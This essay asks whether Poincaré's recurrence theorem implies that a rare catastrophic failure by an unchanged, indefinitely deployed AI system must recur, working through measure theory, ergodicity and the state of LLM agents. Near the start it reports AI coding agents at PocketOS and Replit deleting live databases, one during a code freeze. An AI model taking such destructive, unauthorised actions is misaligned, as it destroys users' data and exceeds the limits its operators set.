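# Poincaré Recurrence and Rare Catastrophic Failures in AI Systems Deployed Indefinitely

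## The question and the terms it needs

The Poincaré recurrence theorem is about systems that change over time by a fixed rule. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré published it in 1890, in a study of how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Roughly, it applies when a system has a limited range of possible conditions and its rule never squeezes that range into a smaller part of itself. With negligible exceptions, such a system returns again and again to a condition it has been in before, as closely as anyone cares to specify. Physicists have long applied the theorem to gas in a closed box. It also suggests an argument about AI systems that fail badly but very rarely.

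Suppose an AI model produces a catastrophic output once and then runs forever, unchanged. Must it produce that output again?

Milder failures have already happened. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, together with the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the data in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Nine months earlier, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) described a similar case, in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to alter the software. Recurrence means that a single system returns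 to an earlier state, so these two incidents, which involved different tools, are not an example of it. The question here is about one system that stays unchanged, such as the PocketOS agent if the company had kept it running indefinitely with the same model and the same access.

A deleted database is also a weak example of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets a stricter standard. It calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and an input catastrophic if it would lead to such behaviour. Its example is an engineering assistant that suggests an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. By that standard a single return is unacceptable, so a proof of return would matter even if returns were extremely rare.

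### States, maps and orbits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* illustrates the idea of a state with a lead ball that hangs from the ceiling on a spring. When the ball is pulled down and released, it bobs up and down. Its position and momentum (its mass times its velocity) together fully describe its mechanical condition. Position alone is not enough, because the ball passes the middle of its path both on the way up and on the way down, and where it goes next depends on its direction.

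A system's state is everything that, together with the rule of change, determines what the system does next. The state space is the set of all possible states. For an AI system, as for the ball, if two situations have the same description but lead to different next steps, the description has left out part of the state.

The map is the rule that takes the state at one step to the state at the next. Applying the map repeatedly from a starting state gives a sequence of states, which *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems* (Shapiro, 2018) defines as the orbit of the starting state.

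A toy system with ten states, numbered 0 to 9, illustrates these terms. In version A, each state moves to the next one up, and 9 moves back to 0, so the orbit of state 4 is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. State 7 is the failure, in which the agent deletes the database, and the other nine states are ordinary work. In version A, the failure recurs every ten steps forever.

The failure set is the set of states in which the system produces the catastrophic output. In the toy example, it has one member. In a real agent, it would presumably have an enormous number, because the agent could delete the database after any of countless different conversations, each a different state. This makes a return easier, because the system can reach any state in the set without repeating the exact conversation that led to the first disaster.

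### Measure and "almost every"

A measure is a rule that assigns a size to sets of states. In the toy system, the obvious measure is the number of states, so the whole state space has measure ten and the failure set has measure one. Other possible measures are length for points on a line, volume for regions of space, and probability for the outcomes of a chance process.

A state space can have infinitely many states and still have finite measure. *Eternal Recurrence*, an essay on the philosophy blog Fake Nous, illustrates this with the numbers between 2 and 5, which are infinite in number but fill an interval of length three. The theorem needs only finite measure, a much weaker requirement than a finite number of states.

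A single point on the line has length zero, and so does any finite collection of points, even though counting them gives a number above zero. Mathematicians use this feature of length to define "almost every" exactly. As Ulcigrai explains in the lecture notes *Ergodicity*, a property holds for almost every point if the points where it fails form a set of measure zero. For example, almost every number between 2 and 5 is different from 3. There can even be infinitely many exceptions, as long as together they have measure zero.

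A map preserves a measure if every set of states has the same measure as the set of states that land in it at the next step. Version A meets this condition. For example, the states that land in the set {3, 7} are 2 and 6, so both sets contain two states, and the counts match for any other set as well.

If an even coat of paint covered the whole state space and moved with the states, a measure-preserving map would leave the coat even. Changing version A so that state 8 goes to 0 instead of 9 gives a map that does not preserve the count. After one step, state 0 would have a double coat, because the paint from both 8 and 9 moves there, and state 9 would have none.

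### The argument from recurrence

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. The deployed system is a map on a state space of finite measure.
2. The map preserves that measure.
3. The failure set has positive measure.
4. The system has been in the failure set.

Therefore the system will almost surely return to the failure set, infinitely often.

The conclusion follows from the premises by Poincaré's theorem, which states that almost every state in a set of positive measure has an orbit that returns to the set infinitely often. The conclusion holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one, because the theorem allows for exceptional states. A system could in principle be in one of them, but a state picked at random from the failure set, in proportion to measure, has probability zero of being exceptional. Version A has no exceptional states, because its measure counts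 states and only the empty set has a count of zero. All four premises hold in version A once the system has passed through state 7, and the conclusion is plainly true.

In premise 3, positive measure means any size above zero, however small. The Alignment Research Center's researchers imagine a catastrophe that happens only when a model's output is extreme in twenty respects at once. If each of these is caused by a different feature inside the model, and the features are independent and each have a probability of one in a hundred, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of testing would be likely to find it. A failure set of that measure would still satisfy premise 3, just as one that took up half the state space would.

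The fact that a failure happened (premise 4) does not always imply that the failure set has positive measure (premise 3). It does if the measure is a plain count, but under other measures a non-empty set can have measure zero, just as the single number 3 has no length. *Eternal Recurrence* makes a similar point about time, that an exact state can take up zero per cent of an infinite history and still occur once. A single bad output in the logs therefore proves that the failure set is not empty, but not that it has positive measure under a measure that the map preserves.

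That essay is mainly about a related but older and less rigorous argument, which it traces back to Seneca and Nietzsche. The argument assumes that the world has a finite number of possible states, so given infinite time it must repeat one. If each state determines the next, everything after the repeat happens again too. The essay lists several faults in this argument. Two particles can be at infinitely many different distances from each other, so even a world of two particles need never run out of new states. The universe may be infinitely large. Determinism is also probably false, in which case a repeated state need not lead to the same events. The essay's repaired version replaces exact repetition with return to a region of similar states, which is the kind of return that matters for a failure set.

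The first half of the old argument is sound for systems with a finite number of separate states. Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that systems of limited size with only discrete elements must eventually repeat themselves. The toy system has ten states, so any eleven successive states must include a repeat. But this guarantees only that *some* state repeats, not that state 7 does. An agent could fall into an endless loop of harmless work and still fit Wolfram's observation. The four-premise argument adds a reason to expect a return to the failure in particular, and most of that reason comes from premise 2.

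Showing that a premise is false removes one reason to expect the failure to recur, but does not show that it won't. For example, premise 2 is false for the count in the altered toy, where 8 jumps to 0, but the failure still recurs every nine steps instead of every ten.

### At least once, again, and soon

People who worry about rare failures in AI systems tend to switch between three claims: that the failure will happen at least once, that it will happen again, and that it will happen soon. Only the second is the conclusion of the argument from recurrence.

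Much of the research on rare failures concerns whether a failure happens at least once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. They ask how likely it is that at least one query in a deployment will draw out a given behaviour, such as working instructions for making chlorine gas. This is the right quantity for the gravest risks, since, as they point out, a single failure can be catastrophic. But it doesn't distinguish a model that gives the instructions once from one that gives them a thousand times. Their reasoning also starts from a probability of failure on each query and combines these probabilities across queries, so it doesn't need the measure-preserving map that Poincaré recurrence requires.

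*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay from the online debate on AI safety, is closer to the argument from recurrence and easy to confuse with it. The essay worries that a machine that learns and modifies itself indefinitely will sooner or later end up on an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe. It opens with a remark by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "We don't have static software." The argument from recurrence, however, applies to static systems, in which the rule of change stays fixed. The harm in the essay, chiefly human extinction, would also be happening for the first time and would have no occasion to repeat, so the essay too is an argument for "at least once".

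Neither of these claims implies the other. A blown fuse has failed once and cannot blow again unless somebody replaces it. In the other direction, suppose that the ten toy states formed two separate rings, one running from 0 to 4 and the other from 5 to 9. A system at state 7 would return to it every five steps, but a system that started at state 2 would never reach 7 and so would never fail. Premise 4 is necessary because the other three premises don't establish that the system ever enters the failure set.

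"Soon" is independent of both. In version A, a system that starts at state 6 fails at the next step, and one that starts at state 8 takes nine steps to fail. After that, the failure returns every ten steps because the ring has only ten states. With a million states, it would still be certain to return, but only every million steps. A ring in which the failure had a share of 10⁻⁴⁰, as in the Alignment Research Center's example, would need 10⁴⁰ steps for one circuit. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than ten trillion times the present age of the universe. Wolfram considers Poincaré recurrence times in physics so long that they make recurrence "completely irrelevant in practice".

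## What Poincaré's theorem says and does not say

Poincaré proved the theorem in a memoir he wrote for a competition marking the sixtieth birthday of King Oscar II of Sweden. The memoir was about the three-body problem, in particular whether a system like the Earth, Moon and Sun is stable. *Poincaré's Odds* (Mazliak, 2012) recounts that the jury had already picked the memoir for the prize when a colleague found a mistake in the proofs, and that Poincaré made many changes before it appeared in 1890. *Poincaré and the Three-Body Problem* (Chenciner, 2012) adds that he had at first wrongly stated a very strong stability theorem for a simplified version of the problem. He could still prove recurrence, which is a much weaker kind of stability.

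The two versions of the memoir contained different recurrence theorems. In the prize version, Poincaré showed that some trajectories pass through any given region infinitely often, however small the region. In 1890 he added that the trajectories that start in the region but don't keep returning have a total probability of zero. For AI failures, the addition matters more than the original result, because if only some failure states led back to failure, a system that had failed once might well have been in one that didn't.

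Measure theory did not exist yet, and Mazliak thinks "probability" was a convenient way for Poincaré to express how small a set is. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Poincaré return theorem*, Constantin Carathéodory improved the proof in 1919 by defining measure abstractly, with four axioms. He then assumed only that the system preserves such a measure and that the measure of the whole space is finite. These assumptions don't involve planets or forces, so anyone can try to apply the theorem to software.

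### The modern statement

The statement uses the following symbols:

- X is the state space, and A is a set of states in X, such as the failure set.
- T is the map. T(x) is the state that comes after x, and Tⁿ(x) is the state n steps after x.
- T⁻¹(A) is the preimage of A, the set of states that land in A at the next step. T⁻ⁿ(A) is the set of states that land in A after exactly n steps.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the measure, so μ(A) is the size of A.

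Suppose that μ(X) is finite and that μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every measurable set A. If μ(A) is greater than zero, then for almost every state x in A, Tⁿ(x) is in A for infinitely many n.

In version A of the toy system, the ten states form a single ring. Let A be the failure set {7}. Then T⁻¹(A) is {6}, T⁻³(A) is {4}, and T¹⁰(7) is 7 again.

The set A can have any shape. Poincaré wrote about regions of space, but according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, positive measure is enough. This is useful here because a real agent's failure set is probably scattered across the state space in many pieces.

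### The proof

The proof in Ulcigrai's lecture notes starts with the set W of states in A that never return to A. The aim is to show that μ(W) = 0.

The sets W, T⁻¹(W), T⁻²(W) and so on form an infinite sequence, in which T⁻ⁿ(W) contains the states that will be in W after n steps.

**No two of these sets overlap.** Suppose some state x belonged to both T⁻²(W) and T⁻⁵(W). Then x would be in W after two steps and again after five. Since W is part of A, the state x reached after two steps would return to A three steps later. But that state is in W, and states in W never return to A. The same contradiction arises for any other pair of sets in the list.

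Each set in the list is the preimage under T of the one before it, and T preserves measure, so every set has measure μ(W).

Since the sets don't overlap, their measures add up, and the sum μ(W) + μ(W) + μ(W) + … cannot exceed μ(X), which is finite. If X had measure 1 and W had measure 0.01, the first 101 sets would have a total measure of 1.01, which is too large. If μ(W) were smaller but still positive, it would take more sets to exceed μ(X), but the sum would still exceed it. Therefore μ(W) = 0.

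The proof works because an endless supply of separate sets, all of the same size above zero, would need more room than X has. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) relies on the same principle.

So far the proof gives one return. To get infinitely many, suppose a state x in A returns only finitely often, and let its last visit to A be at step k, with k = 0 if it never returns. The state at step k is in A and never comes back, so it is in W. This puts x in T⁻ᵏ(W), which has measure zero like every other set in the list. Every state that returns only finitely often is therefore in the union of these sets, which has measure zero because it is a countable union of sets of measure zero.

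Lopes (2025) proves the same result differently in *Hamiltonian Systems as an Example of Invariant Measure*. He groups the states of A by their exact number of returns. If the set of states with exactly five returns had positive measure, the first part of the theorem would apply to it, so one of its states would eventually reach another state in the set. That second state would then return five more times, so the first would return at least six times, contradicting the assumption that it returns exactly five times.

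### Why the proof uses preimages

Many versions of the proof follow W forwards instead, through T(W), T²(W) and so on. This works if the map is invertible, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor. *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (2008) notes that the standard argument that the forward images don't overlap depends on this property. A program that overwrites a value can reach the same state from two different states, so a proof that needs invertibility would leave out a lot of software.

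The lecture notes for Harvard's *Probability Theory* course include an example in which the state is a point on a circle, given by its angle, and each step doubles the angle and drops any full turns. For example, 100° goes to 200°, which goes to 40°. The arc from 0° to 90° spreads over the arc from 0° to 180°, so its forward image is twice as long. Yet the map preserves length in the sense the theorem requires. The states that land between 0° and 90° are those between 0° and 45° and those between 180° and 225°, which add up to 90°.

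Under the doubling map, the forward images of a set grow, so they don't have equal measure. They can also overlap without any state having returned, because 10° and 190° both go to 20°. The 2008 paper's repair drops invertibility and allows overlaps of measure zero, but it still assumes that forward images keep their measure. It therefore doesn't cover the doubling map, although the proof by preimages does.

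### What happens without the conditions

If μ(X) is infinite, the sets can all fit in X without overlapping. Ulcigrai's example is the number line with the map that adds 1 at each step. This map preserves length, but a system that starts between 0 and 1 moves right and never returns to that interval. Here W is the interval from 0 to 1, and its preimages are the intervals from −1 to 0, from −2 to −1 and so on, which are separate and equally long, as the proof requires. The theorem can still apply to part of an infinite space if that part has finite measure and the system never leaves it. For this reason *The Poincaré Recurrence Problem of Inviscid Incompressible Fluids* (2007) warns against looking for recurrence "in the whole phase space", the physicist's term for state space.

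If the map does not preserve measure, the sets in the list need not have equal measure. Take the altered toy system, in which 8 goes to 0 instead of 9, and suppose that the failure is state 9 instead of state 7. A system that starts at 9 moves to 0 and never fails again, because no state leads to 9. W is {9}, which has a count of one, but its preimage and all later preimages are empty, so each has a count of zero. The sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + …, which is less than the ten states in the space, so the contradiction that would force a return does not arise.

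### What kind of return, and when

The theorem is about return to a set, not to an exact state. It also applies to another map on the circle, which turns every point by the same angle, whatever that angle is. If the angle is a fifth of a turn, every point is exactly back where it started after five steps. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a turn, no point ever returns exactly, because no number of steps adds up to a whole number of turns, but every point still comes within any chosen distance of its starting position infinitely often.

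The theorem sets no deadline for any particular state to return. Kac's lemma, a later result, gives an average waiting time, but even the packing argument limits how many states can be slow. The set of states that take more than n steps to return doesn't overlap with any of its first n preimages, nor do those preimages overlap with each other, so all n + 1 sets have to fit into X. Poincaré used a bound of this type in 1890, in a version that Mazliak reconstructs. If the failure set takes up a hundredth of the state space, fewer than 1 per cent of its states can take more than 10,000 steps to return for the first time. The bound doesn't identify those states, and the intervals between one state's returns can vary.

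### The exceptional states

The doubling map also gives examples of exceptional states. Let the failure set be the arc from 135° to 225°. A system that starts at exactly 180° fails once, then moves to 0° and never fails again, because twice zero is zero. A system that starts at 157.5° also begins in the failure set. It moves to 315°, then 270°, then 180°, where it fails a second time, and then to 0°, where it stays.

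The same thing happens to every angle that is a full turn multiplied by a whole number and divided by a power of two. Every arc, however short, contains infinitely many such angles, but the total length of all of them is zero. In a passage that Chenciner quotes, Poincaré compared exceptional trajectories to the rational numbers among all numbers. In a popular essay of 1893, he left them out and wrote that a bounded world "will always" return close to its initial state.

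Whether the exceptions can be ignored in practice depends on how the system gets its starting state. Chenciner credits Poincaré with seeing that they have probability zero under any smooth probability distribution over the starting states. But not every system starts at random in this way. The exceptional angles have measure zero, yet they include every angle that a computer could store as a fraction of a turn in fifty binary digits. Each doubling would shift the digits one place to the left, so the system would be at 0° within fifty steps whatever its starting state.

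A similar point came up in the 1890s, when Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's theorem to attack Ludwig Boltzmann's account of why gases settle into equilibrium. Zermelo rejected the reply that nature might only ever start in exceptional states, partly because the slightest disturbance would push a system out of such a state and into one that recurs. The 2008 paper on Boltzmann describes his reasons as "far from conclusive". *Probability as typicality* offers a more modest reading, in which the theorem shows that recurrence is typical relative to the chosen measure. The map is deterministic, so any randomness has to come from the initial state. Developers choose an AI system's initial state on purpose, so someone would have to argue that the measure has anything to do with that choice.

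This difficulty disappears if the state space is finite and the measure is the count. A map that preserves the count gives each state exactly one predecessor. An orbit in a finite space must eventually repeat a state, and the first state to repeat has to be the starting state, since any other would then have two predecessors. Every state therefore returns exactly, without exception. *Boltzmann and Gibbs* also notes that one-to-one dynamics on a finite number of points is periodic. The argument does not apply to the fifty-digit doubling map, which sends both 0° and 180° to 0° and so does not preserve the count.

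### First visits and ergodicity

A system that has never failed is outside both A and W, so the proof does not apply to it. Version B of the toy system is the earlier arrangement of two separate rings, states 0 to 4 and states 5 to 9, with the failure at state 7.

Version B satisfies every condition of the theorem. It has ten states, each with exactly one predecessor, and the failure set contains one state. Yet a system that starts at 0 never fails. The theorem guarantees only that the system will keep returning to the states it visits, which are 0 to 4.

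The two rings could represent different database permissions. In states 0 to 4 the agent might have read-only access, while in states 5 to 9 it can also delete. If the map never changes the permission, the agent with read-only access is safe however long it runs.

Ergodicity rules out such a split. A measure-preserving map is ergodic if every set E with T⁻¹(E) = E either has measure zero or leaves out only a set of measure zero. The condition T⁻¹(E) = E means the system neither enters nor leaves E. Version A is ergodic, but version B is not, because the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} meets this condition and contains half the states. According to the Harvard notes, a map on a finite space with equal weights is ergodic exactly when its states form a single ring.

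If the system is also ergodic, almost every orbit visits a failure set A of positive measure infinitely often, including orbits that start outside A. Let V be the set of all states whose orbits visit A infinitely often. Adding or removing one step doesn't change whether an orbit does this, so a state is in V exactly when its successor is, and T⁻¹(V) = V. By Poincaré's theorem, V contains almost all of A, so V has positive measure. Ergodicity then implies that V contains almost every state in X. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, for almost every orbit, the long-run share of time spent in A equals A's share of the total measure.

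Ergodicity is a strong assumption, because anything that a system keeps constant can violate it. Lopes shows that a ball on a spring without friction traces a closed ellipse in the space of positions and momenta, with a different ellipse for each energy. The ball returns to its starting state on every cycle, so recurrence holds. But the system is not ergodic, because a ball pulled down two centimetres and released will never drop to five.

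Ergodicity can also depend on details too fine to measure. Rotating a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn is ergodic, as the Harvard notes prove, but rotating it by a rational fraction is not. Rational and irrational fractions lie arbitrarily close together, so no measurement of the angle could determine whether the rotation is ergodic.

Most maps that preserve the count are not ergodic. There are 3,628,800 ways to give each of the ten toy states exactly one successor and one predecessor, and only 362,880 of them, one in ten, produce a single ring. With a million states, the share is one in a million. A system can still reach a particular failure without being ergodic if its current state and the failure state are on the same ring. States 0 and 7 share a ring in exactly half of the 3,628,800 arrangements. That fraction is not an estimate for any real agent, because software is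 not an arrangement picked at random. Finding out which ring an agent is on would require knowing its actual map.

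## What counts as the state of a deployed AI system

The first premise of the argument from recurrence is that the deployed system is a map on a state space of finite measure. This means that the current state determines the next one without outside influence, and that the set of possible states has a finite size. Whether an AI system meets these requirements depends on where its boundary is. A narrow boundary keeps the state space small but leaves out things that affect the next step, and widening it to include them may make the state space infinite.

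In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby calls a set closed under a rule if the rule never leads out of it. He gives the example of the states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the rule "add three". The results are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and only 4 is in the original set, so the set is not closed. The set of all positive integers is closed under the same rule, but it is infinite.

### Candidates for the state

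Take the PocketOS agent again, running indefinitely with the same model and the same access. Its next action could depend on any of the following:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training produced
- the context window, the stretch of text that the model takes in at each step
- the random seed, the starting value for the generator that picks among likely continuations
- saved memory and files, including notes from earlier sessions and the database itself
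- other programs, such as the software that carries out the model's commands
- users, who send new instructions
- the outside world, including the cloud provider, websites and the power supply

The weights stay fixed in an unchanged deployment, so it is simplest to count them as part of the map. Everything else can change from one step to the next.

Even the number of other people using the same server can affect a model's answer. At a temperature setting of zero, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches,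 and the size of the batch can change the order. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which token the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output.

In this account, the server as a whole is deterministic because the full set of requests determines every answer. But if the state includes only one user's prompt, the same prompt can lead to different next steps, depending on the other requests.

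Users and the outside world are harder to include in the state. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as its context window plus any lasting memory. The harness, which is the software around the model, computes the next state from the old state, the model's action and an observation from the environment. The observation might be a user's message or a reply from a database, and the old state doesn't determine it. A model that takes outside input is therefore not a closed system, and Poincaré's theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem requires a map that determines the next state from the current state alone.

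We can get a map without modelling the whole world by including the list of all future inputs in the state and having each step use up the first item. A probability distribution over such lists has a total of one, so the measure is finite. But the map preserves that distribution only if the statistics of the inputs never change, and real users change what they ask, partly because of what the agent has already done.

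### The model on its own

The narrowest boundary contains only a model that continues its own text and receives no new messages. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts the states of such a system. Let T be the number of tokens in the vocabulary (not the map, as elsewhere) and K the number of tokens the context window holds. The states are the Tᴷ texts that fill the window and the shorter texts that come before it is full. The paper's 2025 revision gives the exact total as T(Tᴷ − 1)/(T − 1). Its small example has two tokens and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states.

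GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had a vocabulary of about T = 50,000 tokens and a window of K = 2,048 tokens, which gives around 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Each state can lead to T others, one for each possible next token, so there are about Tᴷ⁺¹ possible transitions, or roughly 10⁹⁶³². For comparison, Zekri and colleagues put GPT-3's training data at 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Current models have much longer windows and therefore many more states, but the number is finite for any fixed vocabulary and window.

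These figures leave out the random seed. Zekri and colleagues treat the choice of token as random, which makes the model a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. They prove that this chain has a unique long-run distribution. But Poincaré's theorem applies to a map, in which each state determines the next one exactly, so the state must also include the internal state of the random number generator. A generator with 128 bits of internal state has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible states, which raises the total for GPT-3 to around 10⁹⁶⁶⁷. That number is still finite, so the state space has finite measure when the measure is the number of states.

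Because the model is a deterministic system with finitely many states, it must eventually repeat a state and then cycle forever. But the cycle may leave out states that the model passed through before entering it.

Version C of the toy system is the same as version A except that state 9 moves to 5 instead of 0. A system that starts at 0 passes once through states 0 to 4 and then repeats states 5 to 9 forever. A failure at state 7 therefore recurs every five steps, while a failure at state 3 happens only once. The state space is finite, but the map does not preserve the count, because states 4 and 9 both move to 5.

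A language model also passes through states that it cannot revisit. Its context grows until the window is full, and then each new token replaces the oldest, so the context never gets shorter. In the 14-state example, six states have fewer than three tokens, and the system can be in each of them only once. A failure that requires a nearly empty window can't recur unless something clears the window. In a chat product, starting a new conversation clears it, but then the system boundary has to include whatever starts the conversation.

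The cycle can also be very short. In the blog post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Cleo Nardo imagines a GPT-3 window of 2,048 zeros. At temperature zero, the model would almost certainly add another zero and the oldest would drop out, leaving the window unchanged. A window full of "the dog and the dog and" cycles through three states. If a random number generator picks the tokens, the text can loop for a long time before the full state repeats, because the generator also has to return to an earlier internal state.

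### A log that only grows

When the model prints another zero, the transcript grows from 5,000 zeros to 5,001, but the contents of the context window stay the same. The same state therefore recurs at every step if the state is only the window, whereas no state ever recurs if it includes the full transcript.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that records each session in an append-only log. The log is separate from the context window, but the agent can fetch parts of it, such as the events leading up to a particular moment. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log contains every model call, tool call and result. The log is part of the state because old entries can influence the agent's later actions. If the agent had no way to read old entries, they would not affect what it did next and could be left out of the state.

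If the log can grow without limit, there are infinitely many possible states. An endless log is an idealisation, as is an endless deployment. A real disk would eventually fill up, and the agent would then have to stop, overwrite old entries or get more storage from outside. If it only ever reused the same disk, it would again have finitely many states.

Unlimited memory also makes the agent's future harder to work out. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. In principle, anyone could run such a machine until a state repeated and then check whether the failure was in the cycle. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, without changing its weights, and showed that together they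 could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation if its memory is unlimited.

Therefore, no general method can determine, for every such agent, whether it will fail again. An agent could fail once, start some long computation, and fail a second time only if the computation finished. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every computation, whether it will finish.

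The simplest model of a growing log is the earlier map that takes x to x + 1, where x is now the number of entries. On the integers, this map preserves counting measure (the number of points in a set), but the total measure is infinite. A real log starts at 0, which has no predecessor, so the model includes the negative integers to keep premise 2 true and leave the finite-measure requirement as the only one that fails. If the failure set is {7}, the system fails when the log has seven entries and never again.

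*Ergodic Theory* (Danilenko and Silva, 2008) notes that this map is ergodic, yet the system never returns to any state. Ergodicity therefore doesn't guarantee recurrence when the measure is infinite.

Failures can still repeat when the state keeps growing, although repetition is no longer guaranteed. If the failure set is the even numbers, the same map returns to it every second step, forever. No state recurs, but the failure does, because it depends only on whether x is even. An agent that wrongly deleted the day's new customer records on every second task would behave like this. Its log would be longer each time, but the damage would be of the same kind. If the failure set were the powers of ten, the failures would come at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, increasingly far apart but without end.

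Premises 1 and 2 have to hold for the same measure, so it isn't enough to replace the count on the integers with a finite measure. For example, the weights could be 1 for 0, ½ each for 1 and −1, ¼ each for 2 and −2, and so on, for a total of 3. The map doesn't preserve this measure, because {1} has measure ½ while {0}, the set of states the map sends to 1, has measure 1.

According to a theorem by Hajian and Kakutani, cited by Danilenko and Silva, an invertible map preserves a finite measure with the same sets of measure zero as the original measure exactly when no set of positive measure has infinitely many images that never overlap. On the integers, repeatedly adding 1 moves {7} to {8}, {9}, {10} and so on. These images never overlap, so the map preserves no such measure.

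### Random walks and the Hopf decomposition

Return can still occur when the state space has infinite measure. George Pólya studied a walker on an endless grid who moves at each step to a neighbouring point chosen with equal probability. He proved, as *Random Walks and Electric Networks* recounts, that the walker is certain to return to the starting point in one and two dimensions but not in three or more. In three dimensions, the probability of return is about 34 per cent. Where return is certain, it happens infinitely often; otherwise, with probability one, the walker returns only finitely many times, according to *On some random walk problems* (2018).

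*A non-backtracking Polya's theorem* (2016) explains the difference through the expected number of returns. This number is the sum, over all k, of the probability that the walker is at the starting point after k steps. If the sum is finite, the walker is not certain to return.

After k steps the walker is typically about √k away from the start, so it has roughly √k likely positions on a line, k on a flat grid and k√k in three dimensions. The probability of being at the start is within a constant factor of one divided by that number for even k, and zero for odd k. The sums of 1/√k and 1/k grow without limit, but the sum of 1/(k√k) does not.

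Each random walk becomes a deterministic map if the state includes the full list of future moves. The measure is then the product of the counting measure on grid points and the probability measure on lists of moves. The map preserves this measure, which is infinite in every dimension, so an infinite measure alone doesn't determine whether the system returns.

The choice of target also matters, as it did with the even numbers. *Random Walks and Electric Networks* includes an exercise to show that a walker in three dimensions will eventually hit a particular straight line, even though it may never return to a particular point. Viewed along its length, the line is a point and the walk is two-dimensional, with pauses when the walker moves parallel to the line.

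The Hopf decomposition, named after Eberhard Hopf, is the part of Poincaré's theorem that still holds when the measure is infinite. It uses wandering sets, which are sets whose successive preimages never overlap. The set W in the proof of Poincaré's theorem is a wandering set, and so is {7} under the map that adds 1.

Danilenko and Silva state the decomposition for invertible maps. The state space divides into two parts, and the system never crosses from one to the other. The conservative part has no wandering set of positive measure. The dissipative part consists of a single wandering set together with all its images and preimages. (Physicists usually use these words for something else, namely whether a system loses energy through friction or similar effects.)

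Almost every state in a positive-measure subset of the conservative part returns to that subset infinitely often, even if the conservative part has infinite measure. States in the dissipative part have no such guarantee. When the map preserves a finite measure, the dissipative part has measure zero, which gives Poincaré's theorem. Pólya's walks are entirely conservative in one and two dimensions and entirely dissipative in three or more.

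A single system can have both a conservative part and a dissipative part. Suppose an agent goes round the ring of version A when logging is off and follows the map that adds 1 along the number line when logging is on. If the agent never changes the setting, the ring is the conservative part and the number line is the dissipative part. The theorem then guarantees another failure only when logging is off.

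Danilenko and Silva also give a test that distinguishes the conservative part from the dissipative part. For a measure-preserving map, the test takes a function that is positive everywhere and has a finite total over the state space, then adds up its values along an orbit. The sum is infinite for almost every starting state in the conservative part and finite for almost every starting state in the dissipative part. On the integers, the weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on provide such a function, and the orbit that starts at 0 has a sum of 2. On the ring, if each state has a weight of 1, the sum grows by ten on every circuit. The test requires the whole orbit, so nobody could apply it to a real agent by watching it for a limited time.

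*L¹ full groups of flows* (2021) proves that, under a measure-preserving map, almost every orbit in the dissipative part visits a set of finite measure only finitely often. For almost every orbit there, a failure can recur forever only if the failure set has infinite measure, like the set of even numbers. In the simple model of the log, an agent that could make a certain mistake only while its log had fewer than a thousand entries would make it at most a thousand times. If it could make the mistake at any length, the failure set might be infinite, and its size alone would not determine how often the mistake happened.

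### Users and the world

A closed system that contains a deployed AI system must also contain its users, the other programs and everything that affects them. The Earth is not closed, because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. The closed system would have to be the whole universe, or a region that nothing outside can influence.

For the measure to be finite, that region would need a limited range of possible physical conditions, for example because its volume and energy were both limited. The recurrence theorem would also require the laws of physics to stay the same and preserve the measure. *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* illustrates this case with a model universe made of gas in a box. If the gas has a final entropy S (roughly, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements available to it), its Poincaré recurrences happen on a time scale of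 order e^S.

Physicists disagree about whether Poincaré recurrence applies to the real universe. *Entropic issues in contemporary cosmology* discusses the proposal that the region within our cosmological horizon has a finite number of states and will therefore return to earlier ones, but notes that cosmologists generally discount the idea because their models are unbounded. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* finds that, in an idealised universe whose expansion accelerates forever, finite entropy appears to conflict with the universe's symmetry. One possibility it raises is that such a space always decays before a recurrence can happen.

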